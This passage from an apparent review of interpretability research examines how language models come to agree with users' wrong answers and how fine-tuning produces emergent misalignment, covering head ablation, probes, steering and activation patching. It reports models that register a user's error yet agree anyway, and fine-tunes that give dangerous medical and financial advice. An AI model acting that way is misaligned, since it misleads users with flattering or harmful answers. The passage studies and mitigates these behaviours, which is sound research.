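The tuning did little to reduce another kind of sycophancy. On survey questions with no right answer, about philosophy, politics and language research, the tuned model sided with the user 81.3% of the time, compared with 83.5% before tuning.

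### Early opinions and late answers

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Truth Is Overridden*, used the second set-up to test seven models of roughly 7 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions from MMLU. The user's opinion was always wrong, and the models agreed with it 63.7% of the time on average. Whether the user claimed to be a beginner or an expert hardly affected how often they agreed. Models agreed more when the opinion was phrased as "I believe" than as "they believe".

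Wang and colleagues used the logit lens to see when the wrong answer takes over. This method applies the model's final conversion into logits to the residual stream at earlier layers, which gives a rough idea of what the model would answer if it stopped there. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the right and wrong options scored about the same in the early layers. Around layers 16 to 19, the user's option began to score higher if the prompt contained an opinion, and the right option began to score higher if it didn't. Wang and colleagues describe this as a late override of what the model knows, although the right answer never had a clear lead in the run with the opinion.

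They then patched a whole layer's activation in both directions. Copying it from the run without an opinion into the run with one reduced Llama's sycophancy by 36%, and the reverse patch raised it to 47%. This is weaker causal evidence than it sounds, because they patched layer 32, the model's last. By that point the model has nearly settled on its answer, so the patch mostly copies one answer over another and would have worked wherever in the network the sycophancy came from.

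Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) found in *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models* that the opinion arrives earlier. They added a control that most patching studies lack. Suppose the right answer to a question is D, helium, and the user's opinion is B, hydrogen. In the opinion run, the model changes its answer from D to B because of the user's opinion. In the control run, the user gives no opinion, but the labels of the two options are swapped, so helium is now B. The model again changes its answer from D to B, this time correctly. A head that only helps to output the chosen letter should matter in both runs, while a head that carries the user's opinion should matter only in the opinion run.

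They patched the last-token residual stream from the plain prompt into each of the two runs, one layer at a time. In the label-swapped run, patching had almost no effect until layer 17. In the opinion run, it began to restore the right answer around layer 12, several layers before the logit lens shows any preference. The opinion is evidently represented by then, but not yet as a preference for an answer.

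Individual heads fell into the same two groups. From layer 17 onward, a head's effects in the two runs were strongly correlated (0.85), so these heads probably retrieve answers in general. In the earlier layers the correlation was only 0.26, and some heads had a sizeable effect only in the opinion run. Ablating a few of these opinion heads removed most of the sycophancy in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and barely reduced accuracy on plain questions. In the Mistral and Gemma models tested, the opinion signal was spread over more heads.

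Without the label swap, a researcher could mistake the answer-retrieval heads for sycophancy heads, because the answer-retrieval heads would easily beat random heads in any experiment that scores the answer.

The opinion heads also didn't depend on answer letters. On TriviaQA, where the model writes its answer freely, 8 of the 10 strongest early heads were the same as on MMLU. But "Are you sure?", which proposes no alternative, acted through different heads, which suppressed the model's original answer and promoted a new one.

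### Steering at heads chosen by probes

Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, skipped patching. They challenged Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B on questions from TruthfulQA, a set built around common misconceptions, and trained probes to distinguish dialogues in which the model gave in from those in which it stood firm. They trained separate probes on the residual stream, the MLP outputs and every attention head, then steered against the probe's direction at each kind of location. These are the shares of right answers that the models abandoned after a challenge:

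| Intervention | Gemma-3-4B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.7% | 51.7% |
| Prompt to stay truthful | 40.7% | 37.5% |
| Steering at selected heads | 34.4% | 25.0% |
| Random direction at heads | 45.1% | 42.7% |
| Steering the residual stream | 41.2% | 44.2% |
| Steering MLP outputs | 43.9% | 44.4% |

In Gemma, the best residual-stream probe was right 99.6% of the time, but steering there did nothing useful, much as with the lie detectors in the previous section.

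The Llama result is convincing, but the Gemma result isn't. All the percentages are consistent with a test of 164 questions. If that was the test's size, Llama abandoned 44 of 85 right answers without steering and 21 of 84 with it, while Gemma abandoned 35 of 86 without steering and 31 of 90 with it.

Gemma's accuracy after the challenge rose from 42.6% to 53.6%, or by about 18 questions. Ten of those were questions it had first answered wrongly and then corrected. So the steering may have helped Gemma more to reconsider wrong answers after the challenge than to keep correct ones.

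Genadi and colleagues also compared their direction with the one that an earlier method uses to make models more truthful. Only about a third of the top 32 heads were the same for both. Steering toward truthfulness made both the first and second answers more accurate but did not change how often the model gave in. They conclude that being accurate and resisting pressure depend on related but mostly separate mechanisms.

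### Heads that register the error

In *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, Manav Pandey argues nearly the opposite. A sycophantic model might fail to detect the user's error, or it might detect the error and agree anyway. Pandey looked for evidence of the second possibility in twelve open-weight models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters.

The method ranks heads twice. The first ranking uses prompts like "I believe the answer to this question is Sydney. Am I correct?", with either a wrong or a right answer, and scores each head by how much its average output differs between the two. The second ranking does the same for plain true and false statements about other facts. In Gemma-2-2B, 13 of the top 15 heads appeared in both rankings. Across the twelve models, the overlap ranged from 40% to 87%. Pandey also used path patching to measure the effects of individual connections in Gemma-2-2B,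 and these effects correlated at 0.99 between the two tasks.

These rankings compare prompts in which the user is wrong with prompts in which the user is right, rather than comparing runs in which the model agrees with runs in which it objects. A head that simply responds to false claims would therefore rank highly in both lists. The overlap supports the idea that the model registers the error, but it doesn't show that the same heads produce the agreement. The amount of overlap also depends on the ranking method. When Pandey ranked heads by patching them one at a time, 10 of the top 15 overlapped in Gemma-2-2B but only 3 of 15 in Llama-3.1-8B.

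Setting the 13 shared heads in Gemma-2-2B to zero raised its rate of agreement with wrong users from 28% to 81%, while its accuracy at judging true and false statements barely changed, from 69% to 70%. So these heads normally reduce sycophancy, and a developer who silenced them thinking they caused it would make the model much more sycophantic. The shared heads shifted the logit difference by 3.91, compared with 0.61 for random heads with equally large output weights, so the effect isn't just due to the size of their weights.

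The model judges statements equally well without the 13 heads, which is odd because they rank near the top for that task. Either other components can take over the task, or these heads respond to false statements but aren't needed to judge them.

Zeroing the 25 shared heads in Qwen3-8B had the opposite effect, reducing agreement with wrong users from 100% to 39%. Pandey reports that factual accuracy was preserved here too, but it was 50% both before and after, no better than guessing. Researchers therefore can't tell from the ranking alone whether zeroing the heads will help or hurt.

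In Llama-3.1-70B, the shared heads no longer pass the test of necessity. Ablating all 57 of them changed the agreement rate by only 3.5 points (95% confidence interval −10 to +17). Patching in their activations from prompts with a right answer still restored about 13% of the difference between the two runs, while patching random heads restored less than 1%. Pandey attributes the ablation result to redundancy in larger models, which the self-repair experiments described earlier make plausible. But ablation would give the same result if the model didn't ordinarily rely on these heads.

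Pandey gets a larger effect at this size by removing the sycophancy direction from the residual stream. Doing so raised agreement in Llama-3.3-70B by 27 points, a result that doesn't depend on the list of heads.

### Less sycophancy with the same internal signal

Pandey then asked what happens to the shared heads when training makes a model less sycophantic. Llama-3.3-70B, Meta's update of Llama-3.1-70B with new post-training, agreed with wrong users 3.5% of the time, down from 39%. But the overlap between the two head rankings fell only from 57 of 72 to 51 of 72.

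In two controlled experiments, Pandey trained Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-2B with direct preference optimization on 1,000 pairs of better and worse replies. Agreement with wrong users fell from 28% to 2% in Mistral and from 52% to 28% in Gemma. To check whether the internal signal had survived, Pandey trained a probe to recognize when a user was wrong and tested it on plain true and false statements. The probe's score is the chance that it rates a random false statement as more likely to be false than a random true one, so guessing would score 0.5. The score fell slightly, from 0.844 to 0.836 in Mistral and from 0.674 to 0.648 in Gemma. Training on the same prompts with the preferences randomly shuffled changed the score by no more than 0.002.

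A model's behaviour can therefore change a lot while the signal researchers located stays almost the same. The training pairs rewarded both agreeing with users who were right and correcting users who were wrong, so the model still had to tell the two apart. The probe also cannot show whether the same heads still use the signal in the same way.

Pinpoint tuning had a different effect on its heads. When Chen, Huang and colleagues repeated their path patching on the tuned model, the influence of one of the strongest heads on the apology score had dropped from 3.8% to 0.6%. They had trained those heads directly, and they measured the heads' influence on the output rather than the information in them. The two findings are compatible, but Pandey's training experiments support the claim that "the circuit persists" only in the sense that the model still detects the error, not in the sense that the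 same heads still drive the reply.

### One circuit for several kinds of cue

Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Many Biases, One Circuit*, treat sycophancy as one case of a broader weakness. They gave models multiple-choice questions with four kinds of cue toward a wrong option:

- a user's suggestion, such as "I think the answer is B"
- a made-up earlier answer attributed to the model
- an irrelevant fact about the wrong option
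- a worked example in which the same question has the wrong answer

A flip is a question that the model answers correctly without the cue but with the cued option when the cue is present. For each flip, they replaced a head's output at the last token with its output on the same question without the cue, and checked whether the model then answered correctly. They ranked the heads by how many flips each reversed when patched alone, then patched the top eight together on other questions.

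This reversed 92% of flips in Llama-3.1-8B, 85% in Qwen-2.5-7B and 69% in Gemma-2-9B, across all four kinds of cue. Random sets of eight heads reversed at most 8%. In Qwen-2.5-14B the top eight reversed only 44%, so the mechanism there is more spread out. In Gemma-2-2B, Gupta and colleagues tested seven heads, on user suggestions only, and reversed 80%. In the two models where they tried choosing heads without one kind of cue, those heads still reversed 60% to 98% of the flips that cue caused, which is good evidence that the biases share a mechanism.

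The patching result is evidence of sufficiency, since each patch restores an activation from a run that gave the right answer. Ablating single heads showed that none was necessary in four of the five models, where ablating the best head reduced flips by at most 1 percentage point more than ablating a random one. The patch is limited as a way to fix a model because it needs a run that already gives the right answer, as does copying honest activations into a lying model.

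### Where the circuit comes from

Gupta and colleagues found that the sycophancy heads are present before alignment training starts, although researchers often blame sycophancy on that training because human raters tend to prefer answers that agree with them.

Much of the impression that chat tuning makes models give in more comes from the format of the test. A base model, which has had no assistant training, rarely answers questions correctly in a chat format, so it has few right answers to change. In chat format, the base version of Llama-3.1-8B gave in to the cue on 0% of the questions that both versions could answer, and the chat version on 47.5%. In plain text, the base version gave in on 75% and the chat version on 58%. Tuning made giving in less frequent in four of the six models they compared this way. It seemed to make it more frequent in OLMo-2-7B, from 33% to 43%, though that increase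 wasn't significant when they scored the model's written text.

They also copied the base model's query and output weights for six of the heads into Tulu-3-8B, a tuned version of the same model. If alignment had built the sycophancy into those weights, the tuned model should have behaved like the base model again. But it still followed cues 81% to 82% of the time, compared with 80% before. The test is limited because a copied head still gets its input from the other, tuned layers.

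Assistant training makes the circuit work in chat. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned the Llama base model on about 200 ordinary assistant conversations that contained no cues. The model then followed 86% to 94% of cues in chat format. Training on the full set of 939,000 examples had not produced a higher rate. Patching the eight heads from the released chat model reversed 54% to 73% of the new flips. A developer could apparently produce this kind of sycophancy without any data that rewards agreement.

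Reinforcement learning, the last stage of training, makes the cues somewhat more powerful. Gupta and colleagues compared models just before and just after this stage, and the cue's effect on the probability of the wrong option grew in 12 of 13 comparisons. In two models, they ran each version with the other's attention patterns in six middle layers. When the cue was a user's suggestion, this swap moved the effect 61% to 73% of the way to the other version's level. Their first control failed in Tulu-3-8B, where swapping the patterns in some random sets of layers moved the effect just as far. Those sets contained layer 17, which holds one of the circuit's main heads. When they used random sets that excluded all the circuit's layers, the effect moved less than 30% of the way.

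The account is weakest for free-form answers. On open trivia questions where the user suggested a wrong answer, patching the circuit in Gemma-2-2B reversed 15.6% of flips, while patching random heads reversed up to 7.1%. In Llama-3.1-8B, patching the circuit reversed 4 of 56 flips, and the best random set reversed 3. Most of what makes these models give in when they write out an answer must therefore lie outside the circuit. Researchers find the same gap when they steer against sycophancy in long answers.

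### Turning down attention to the cue

For mitigation, Gupta and colleagues tried reducing how much attention the model pays to the cue. They multiplied the attention weights on the cue's tokens by a factor $\lambda$ and rescaled all the weights so that they still added up to 1. If the cue normally gets a share $A$ of a head's attention, its new share is

$$A' = \frac{\lambda A}{\lambda A + (1 - A)}$$

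A cue that had half of the attention keeps about 9% of it when $\lambda$ is 0.1, and none when $\lambda$ is 0.

Gemma-2-2B's sycophancy clearly needs reducing. When the user wrote "I know nothing about this topic and I'm almost certainly wrong" and then named an option, the model chose that option 71% of the time, compared with 14% without the cue.

With $\lambda$ at 0.1, scaling removed 75% of the sycophancy that a plain suggestion adds in Gemma-2-2B, but also 76% of the accuracy that a correct suggestion adds. In a smaller test on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the figures were 85% and 60%. The model becomes less influenced by the user's suggestions, whether or not they are correct. That might be acceptable in an exam, but it is undesirable in an assistant whose users often have information it lacks.

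This mitigation scales attention in every head and layer, so it doesn't depend on having found the right heads. It does require knowing which words are the cue, and the circuit helped somewhat with finding them. In Gemma-2-2B, Gupta and colleagues masked the six tokens that one of the circuit's heads attends to most. This restored the right answer on 88% of the free-form questions they tested, about as many as masking the exact words of the wrong suggestion did. When there was no cue, the same masking reduced accuracy on those questions to 84%, although masking a random stretch of text reduced it nearly as much.

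### Whether the studies found the same heads

The five studies that select heads each compare different runs and score a different thing:

| Study | What differs between the runs | What selects a head | Result of intervening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen, Huang and colleagues | User doubts or endorses the answer | Effect on "Apologies" against "Yes" | Ablation cuts apologies from 100% to 18% |
| Chen, Ying and colleagues | User states a wrong opinion or none | Effect on the answer letter, but not after a label swap | Ablation removes most sycophancy in Llama |
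| Genadi and colleagues | Model gives in or stands firm | Accuracy of a probe | Steering halves sycophancy in one of two models |
| Pandey | User is wrong or right | Change in the head's output | Zeroing raises sycophancy in Gemma-2-2B and lowers it in Qwen3-8B |
| Gupta and colleagues | Prompt has a cue or doesn't | Number of answers it restores | Patching reverses 69% to 92% of flips in three models |

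Studies with similar set-ups find similar heads. Gupta and colleagues' strongest head in Llama-3.1-8B is head 24 in layer 17. A separate study, *How LLMs Are Persuaded* (2026), finds that the main head behind persuasion in the previous Llama model is in the same position. The two studies also find the same main head in OLMo-2-7B.

The strongest head in the cue-following circuit is in layer 17, where Chen, Ying and colleagues found that answer retrieval begins. They suggest that the heads from the persuasion study are general answer-selection heads. If so, the model probably uses this head to pick any answer, right or wrong. Patching it would still reverse flips, because it would restore the answer chosen without the cue. Two of the circuit's other heads are in layer 15, among the layers that contain the opinion heads, so the circuit may well include both opinion heads and answer-selection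 heads.

Two of the studies also share a second model, Gemma-2-2B, but Pandey's main example there, head 6 in layer 15, isn't one of the seven heads in Gupta and colleagues' circuit. Resetting those seven heads to the values they have when the prompt contains no cue makes the model less sycophantic, while zeroing Pandey's 13 heads makes it more sycophantic. Both results make sense if Gupta and colleagues' heads carry the user's suggestion to the answer and Pandey's carry the signal that the suggestion is wrong.

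Pandey also disputes Genadi and colleagues' finding of limited overlap between truthfulness and sycophancy, and attributes it to differences in prompt format. Format may explain part of the finding, but the two studies also measured different things. Genadi and colleagues trained probes to detect whether the model gives in, while Pandey's direction tracks whether the user is wrong. Both findings could be correct if a model uses one set of heads to detect an error and another to determine how it responds.

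Results can depend on the output measure even within one model. Chen, Huang and colleagues selected heads by their effect on the word "Apologies", but apologizing and abandoning an answer are different behaviours. Mistral-7B admitted to a mistake after 95% of its correct answers but still kept 64% of them. In one of Genadi and colleagues' examples, the steered model still told the user "You are absolutely correct to question me! My apologies", but then repeated its original, correct answer. A circuit for apologizing may partly be a circuit for politeness, which would explain why removing it affected apologies much more than accuracy.

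Their version of path patching narrows the search further by holding all other heads fixed, so it can only find heads whose effect on the output doesn't pass through another head. The opinion heads seem to work mainly by changing what later heads retrieve, so this method would largely miss them.

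## Patching activations from a better-aligned model into a worse one

The patching experiments so far mostly compared two prompts in one model. Another variant runs the same prompt through two versions of a model, such as those before and after safety training, and copies activations from one version, the donor, into the other.

Because both versions read the same text, any difference between their activations comes from training. Researchers can therefore study behaviours that no change of prompt switches on or off. For example, a model trained to give harmful advice may give it however the user words the question. There is then no clean prompt to patch from, but researchers can patch from the model as it was before that training. However, the comparison also picks up everything else the training changed, such as tone and format.

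Both models need to come from the same base model. Fine-tuning usually leaves each component in roughly the same role, so an activation vector copied from one model means about the same thing in the other. Models trained separately from scratch don't have this correspondence.

The donor must already have the desired behaviour, as the honest run did in the lying experiments. If the donor got that behaviour from safety training, developers could simply deploy the donor, so patching is more useful for explaining what the training did than for aligning a model. Patching has more practical appeal when the donor is the original model and the recipient is a fine-tune that went wrong, since the fine-tune may also have learned something worth keeping.

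### Safety neurons

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*, looked for the MLP neurons responsible for the effects of safety training in Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B. They trained each base model on ordinary conversations to get a chat model, then trained the chat model with direct preference optimization on pairs of more and less harmful replies to get a safety-tuned model.

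To find candidates, they gave both models the same prompts, each followed by the chat model's reply, and computed a change score for every neuron:

$$\text{change score} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(a_t^{\text{chat}} - a_t^{\text{safe}}\right)^2}$$

Here $a_t$ is the neuron's activation at reply token $t$, and $T$ is the number of tokens, about 40,000 from 200 prompts. If a neuron's activations on three tokens are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.1 in the chat model and 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3 in the safety-tuned one, they differ by 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2, which gives a score of 0.14. That would be unusually high, since only 876 neurons in Llama scored above 0.1.

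A high score shows that a neuron changed, not that the change made the model safer. Chen and colleagues tested this by patching, which they repeated at every token because a harmful reply can't be judged from its first word:

1. Run the safety-tuned model on the prompt and the reply so far, and store the activations of the selected neurons.
2. Run the chat model on the same text, with those activations in place of its own.
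3. Add the token that the patched model chooses, and go back to the first step.

They patched the 20,000 neurons with the highest scores, which is 5.7% of the neurons in Llama, 4.4% in Mistral and 2.9% in Gemma. A separate model then scored how harmful each reply was. Chen and colleagues report that patching recovered over 90% of the safety-tuned model's safety, but that figure seems to compare raw scores, so it credits the patch with safety that the chat model already had. Their scores also give the share of the improvement from safety tuning that patching recovered:

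| Test prompts | Llama-2-7B | Mistral-7B | Gemma-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 102% | 97% | 81% |
| RedTeam | 104% | 87% | 67% |
| HarmBench | 81% | 82% | 71% |
| JailBreakLLMs | 80% | 74% | 77% |

These are still large effects, and perplexity on ordinary text rose by at most 0.1. When Chen and colleagues patched the same neurons into the base models, which had no chat training, they recovered about two thirds of the difference on BeaverTails.

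As a control, they patched random neurons, matching the selected set's count in each layer, and saw no effect. This shows that not just any 20,000 neurons would work. But this test is fairly easy to pass. Most neurons barely changed during safety tuning, so copying a random set of them leaves the chat model almost as it was. A harder control would patch neurons that changed as much as the selected ones, but for some other reason.

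Another of their experiments suggests that the neurons wouldn't look very specific under such a control. They trained models for helpfulness instead of safety, ranked the neurons again, and found about 15,000 on both lists. Copying these neurons' activations from the safety-tuned Llama into the helpfulness-tuned one made its replies 12.9 points safer but 3.5 points less helpful. "Safety neurons" is therefore a misleading name for most of them, since both kinds of training use them but push their activations to different values.

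The experiment doesn't show whether these neurons caused the change or only passed it on. Chen and colleagues trained with (IA)³, which they set up to learn one scaling factor for each MLP neuron and leave all other weights fixed. Safety training had to act through neurons because nothing else could change, so the result is weak evidence about whether ordinary training would act through neurons or attention heads. A neuron's activation also depends on earlier neurons, which training rescaled too. In Llama and Mistral, most of the selected neurons are in deep layers, where they receive the combined effect of many earlier changes. Copying only the learned scaling factors of the 20,000 neurons into the chat model, and applying them to its own activations, would show how much of the change originates in those neurons.

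The list is at least stable, as the selected neurons overlapped by more than 95% across five training runs with different random seeds. A later version of the study, *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment*, again reports that they make up about 5% of all neurons.

The neurons can also be used without running a donor model. Chen and colleagues trained a classifier on the activations of 1,500 of them, read at the last token of the prompt, to predict whether the reply would be harmful. Its accuracy averaged 79.4% on test sets it hadn't seen. Prediction requires only correlation, so the classifier would work equally well if the neurons were only relays.

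### Is alignment in one layer?

Chaudhury (2025), in *Alignment Is Localized*, makes a bolder claim from a smaller experiment, which patched whole layers between Llama-3.2-1B and its instruction-tuned version. The data were 80 prompts from a set that Anthropic collected, each with one reply that people preferred ($y^+$) and one that they rejected ($y^-$). The measure is the gap between the log-probabilities of the two replies:

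$$\Delta \log p = \log p(y^+ \mid x) - \log p(y^- \mid x)$$

Copying activations from the tuned model into the base model widened this gap, mostly in the middle layers, with a peak around layer 8 of 16. Copying base activations into the tuned model had little effect. By the tests used earlier for circuits, the tuned activations seem sufficient to raise the preference but not necessary for it in the tuned model.

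Replacing the whole residual stream after layer 8 is the same as running the tuned model through layer 8 and the base model from there on. The peak at layer 8 could therefore come entirely from changes that tuning made in earlier layers.

The results for the late layers are harder to explain. If the patch covers every token, as the description implies, patching the last layer makes the base model nearly identical to the tuned model, so it should produce nearly all of the difference between them. Yet Chaudhury reports that late layers contribute little. Either the two models hardly differ on these 80 pairs, and the middle-layer peak is a side effect of joining mismatched halves of the two models, or the patch did less than the text describes.

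Two supporting results also have problems. A regression predicting each pair's gain from how far the activations moved gave a nonzero coefficient only for layer 8, and it was negative (−0.18), so larger changes there went with smaller gains. Chaudhury also found that four principal components of the tuned activations reproduce the full effect, and concluded that alignment occupies a small subspace. These components hold about 15% of the variance according to the text, but the ratio in the accompanying table is 0.986. If they hold 98.6%, we would expect them to reproduce the effect.

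The controls, patching in random noise and patching the base model with its own activations, had almost no effect. Neither control separates the effect of preference tuning from that of everything else Meta did to turn the base model into an assistant. Chaudhury acknowledges the limits of using one pair of models and one small sample. The results suggest that this model's middle layers are worth studying further, which is a much weaker claim than the one in the paper's title.

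### Heads behind emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of harmful examples can make it behave badly on unrelated subjects. Betley and colleagues first showed this with insecure computer code and called it emergent misalignment. Later researchers got the same effect from bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice about extreme sports. The original model is a natural donor of activations to patch into the fine-tuned one.

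Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, trained three fine-tunes of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, one on each of those kinds of advice. Between 27% and 35% of the fine-tunes' answers to questions outside their training subject were misaligned. To find the heads involved, Haseeb and Tahir computed a difference-in-means direction from 50 pairs of misaligned and aligned answers. They then copied each of the 368 heads in the layers before layer 23, one at a time, from a fine-tune into the original model, and measured how far this moved the layer 23 residual stream toward the misaligned direction at the last token of the prompt.

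Heads 1 and 4 in layer 21 and head 3 in layer 18 were among the top five in every fine-tune. If the rankings were independent, the three lists would be very unlikely to share even one head. The top five heads together accounted for about 22% of the movement toward the misaligned direction in the medical model, 48% in the financial model and 52% in the sports model.

The repair went the other way. While each fine-tune wrote its answers, Haseeb and Tahir replaced the outputs of its five heads with the original model's. These are the shares of misaligned answers, with the average over ten random sets of heads from the same layers:

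| Fine-tune | Unpatched | Selected heads | Random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The selected heads outperformed all ten random sets in each model, and the answers stayed coherent. The same replacement in a model trained on good medical advice barely changed its preference between aligned and misaligned answers. The repair is incomplete, especially in the medical model, where more than half of the misaligned answers remained. Each percentage comes from only nine questions with 16 answers each, so new questions could change the figures considerably.

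Haseeb and Tahir then tested whether the three shared heads have the same effect in each fine-tune. They replaced one fine-tune's head outputs with another's and measured the preference for a fixed misaligned answer over an aligned one. A score of 1 means the replacement outputs had the same effect as the model's own, and 0 means they had no more effect than those of the original model's heads. Average scores for the six combinations ranged from 0.59, for medical heads in the financial model, to 1.19, for sports heads in the medical model.

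So the heads are partly interchangeable, but their shared effect is small. Replacing the three heads with the original ones moved the preference score by 0.06 to 0.12, while fine-tuning had moved it by about 0.29 on a separate set of ten questions. Haseeb and Tahir don't report using the model trained on good advice as a donor. If its heads had scored just as high, the result would reflect fine-tuning in general.

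Much of the change probably starts in earlier layers and passes through these heads, because fine-tuning also altered the attention and MLP blocks in those layers. Haseeb and Tahir acknowledge that their patches don't isolate the weights responsible.

Sun and colleagues' comparison of activation and weight patching gives a reason to expect relays at this depth. They studied a model's ability to write in capital letters. Ablating a few of the middle-layer heads selected by activation patching broke this behaviour, but restoring those heads alone recovered little of it. Restoring the shallow neurons selected by weight patching recovered much more. They also traced which neurons supply the top 20 heads, and on average about a third of those neurons matched the ones selected by weight patching. The same experiment on the misaligned Qwen models would copy only the altered weights of the five heads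 into the original model. If the original model stayed aligned, the heads would be relays.

### Repairing a model with 17 heads

A smaller, exploratory experiment came closer to a complete repair. It used a Qwen2.5-7B fine-tune that gives bad medical advice, with the original model as the donor. The search covered 1,008 units: 784 heads and 224 slices of MLP blocks. The researcher patched the 200 most likely candidates one at a time, scored them on multiple-choice medical questions and discarded those that lowered the model's score on science questions. The researcher then added the remaining units to a combined patch one by one, as long as each improved it. The final patch contained 17 heads, all in layers 12 to 19, and no MLP slices.

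The main test had 36 new medical questions with written answers. A judge model rated the answers without knowing which condition they came from:

| Condition | Safe | Borderline | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 30 | 5 | 1 |
| Fine-tune | 3 | 4 | 29 |
| 17 heads patched | 27 | 8 | 1 |
| Three safe answers shown in the prompt | 23 | 4 | 9 |
| Misaligned direction removed | 10 | 8 | 18 |
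| Instruction to be careful | 10 | 3 | 23 |

For instance, the patched model based a child's dose on weight, while the fine-tuned model gave a flat 500 mg. Showing the fine-tuned model three safe answers produced nearly as many safe replies as patching and required no access to the model's internals, but it left nine unsafe replies.

A repeat on Llama-3.1-8B failed at first. The search used a limit, tuned on Qwen, on how much the science score could fall, and this limit ruled out nearly every unit. With a looser limit, the search chose 14 units, and safe answers rose from 3 to 19 out of 30. The original Llama gave 24 safe answers.

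The controls are limited. Random units were tested only on the multiple-choice score, where 17 of them raised the margin for the safe option by 1.5 logits, compared with 8.0 for the selected heads. The selected heads also raised the margin on unrelated science questions by 4.3, compared with 0.2 for random units, so part of the gain may come from a general shift toward correct answers.

Multiple-choice scores also predicted the model's written answers poorly. To test whether the misaligned direction was enough to cause the behaviour, the researcher added it to the original model. The average margin for the safe option fell from 25.1 logits to −0.2, but 9 of 15 written answers were still safe, compared with 12 when the added direction was random. Someone who looked only at the margin would have concluded that this one direction explains the fine-tune.

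All the judged questions were medical, so the experiment shows that the patch repaired the narrow behaviour the fine-tune had learned, but not that it would stop misaligned answers on other subjects. Those answers are what make emergent misalignment a concern.

The bad advice almost certainly originated outside the 17 heads. According to the researcher, training changed only the output weights of MLP blocks. If so, the heads have the same weights in both models, and their outputs can differ only because their inputs do. Patching the heads works because it blocks the signal for bad advice on its way to the answer.

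### Which tokens carry the change

If the heads relay information, the next step is to find out what information they read. For each token, a head computes a key, which helps determine how much later tokens attend to that token, and a value, which determines what they copy from it. The model stores these vectors in the KV cache. In *KV-Cache Patching*, Loos and Eberle (2026) swapped this cache between original models and their fine-tunes. When the original model is given the fine-tune's cache for the prompt, it writes the answer using the fine-tune's representation of the prompt.

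The experiments covered three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters and 12 trained behaviours. Qwen2.5-7B never gave misaligned answers before it was fine-tuned on bad medical advice, but gave them 7.2% of the time afterwards. When the original model used only the fine-tuned model's cache, including the cache for the answer so far, it gave misaligned answers 4.8% of the time. Giving the fine-tuned models the original model's cache removed most of their misalignment. So most of this behaviour comes from how the fine-tuned model processes earlier tokens.

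Skills behaved differently. The ability to extract records in JSON format, for example, didn't transfer with the cache, and the fine-tuned model mostly kept it when given the original model's cache for the prompt. Patching the prompt therefore seems promising as a way to remove misalignment while keeping a useful skill, though Loos and Eberle tested the two in separate fine-tuned models.

A few tokens accounted for most of the effect. These tokens appeared in every training example, mainly in the system prompt and the chat template, which is the fixed text that marks where each speaker's turn begins. The last token of the prompt mattered most for misalignment and sycophancy. Haseeb and Tahir measured the effect of their attention heads at the same position, so the heads may be collecting the change where it can affect the whole answer.

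*The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) describes patching the original model's residual stream into fine-tuned versions of it, one layer at a time. Behaviours that appeared under many different system prompts depended more on the tokens that open the assistant's turn, which are the same in every conversation, while behaviours tied to one context depended more on the system prompt.

This kind of patching narrows down which tokens the effect comes from but not which components, since any layer could have altered the keys and values. The effect may also be specific to light fine-tuning. Loos and Eberle mainly used LoRA adapters with a low learning rate, and when they raised the rate or trained all the weights, the fine-tuned models relied less on the cache.

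### When misalignment returns

A stricter test of a located model component is to prevent training from changing it and see whether the behaviour still develops. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, did this with features from a sparse autoencoder at layer 20 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They compared the original model with a misaligned fine-tune, listed the features whose activations had shifted most, and kept a small set that reliably controlled misalignment when used for steering.

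They then fine-tuned the original model again with a penalty on those features. For a feature that misalignment strengthens, the penalty at each token is

$$\max\left(0,\; z_{\text{tuned}} - z_{\text{original}}\right)^2$$

where $z$ is the feature's activation. An increase from 1 to 3 costs 4, while a decrease costs nothing, so training can still change the feature in the harmless direction. Averaged over six subjects, a strong penalty cut misaligned answers outside the training subject by 93%. Performance on the training task fell by only 4%, and incoherent answers rose by 2.7 percentage points.

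This is better evidence of a causal role than a repair by patching, because in shorter training the features had to change for most of the misalignment to appear. But when Ustaomeroglu and Qu continued the training for much longer, misalignment came back despite the penalty. Their evidence suggests that it then came from other features or layers.

They looked for the new route by patching the original model's activations into the fine-tune at the prompt tokens. Patching earlier layers reduced misalignment most, which suggests that the change now entered before layer 20. But the comparison somewhat favours early layers, because answer tokens attend to the prompt at every layer and a late patch leaves the altered keys and values from all earlier layers in place.

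## Whether steering needs the heads that patching selects

Most of the experiments so far used patching to choose components and then intervened on them, so they don't show whether the same intervention would have worked elsewhere. It might have, since tuning random heads in the pinpoint tuning experiments produced most of the same improvement. A few studies have tested this directly by making the same kind of edit in different places.

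### Editing a fact in the wrong layer

The first of these tests was about facts, not values. Causal tracing, the kind of activation patching that corrupts a subject's name with noise, was the basis for the claim that models recall facts in their early-middle MLP layers. ROME, an editing method that builds on that claim, changes the output weights of one MLP layer so that, for example, the model completes "Autonomous University of Madrid, which is located in" with "Sweden" instead of "Spain". In GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, ROME edits layer 6 by default.

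Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, traced 652 facts in GPT-J one at a time. For many of them, the tracing effect peaked well away from layer 6, in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20. If an edit works by overwriting a stored fact, editing layer 6 should work best for the facts that tracing finds there. To check this, they compared two scores for each fact at nine layers:

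$$\text{tracing effect} = \frac{p_{\text{restored}}(\text{Spain}) - p_{\text{noised}}(\text{Spain})}{p_{\text{clean}}(\text{Spain}) - p_{\text{noised}}(\text{Spain})}$$

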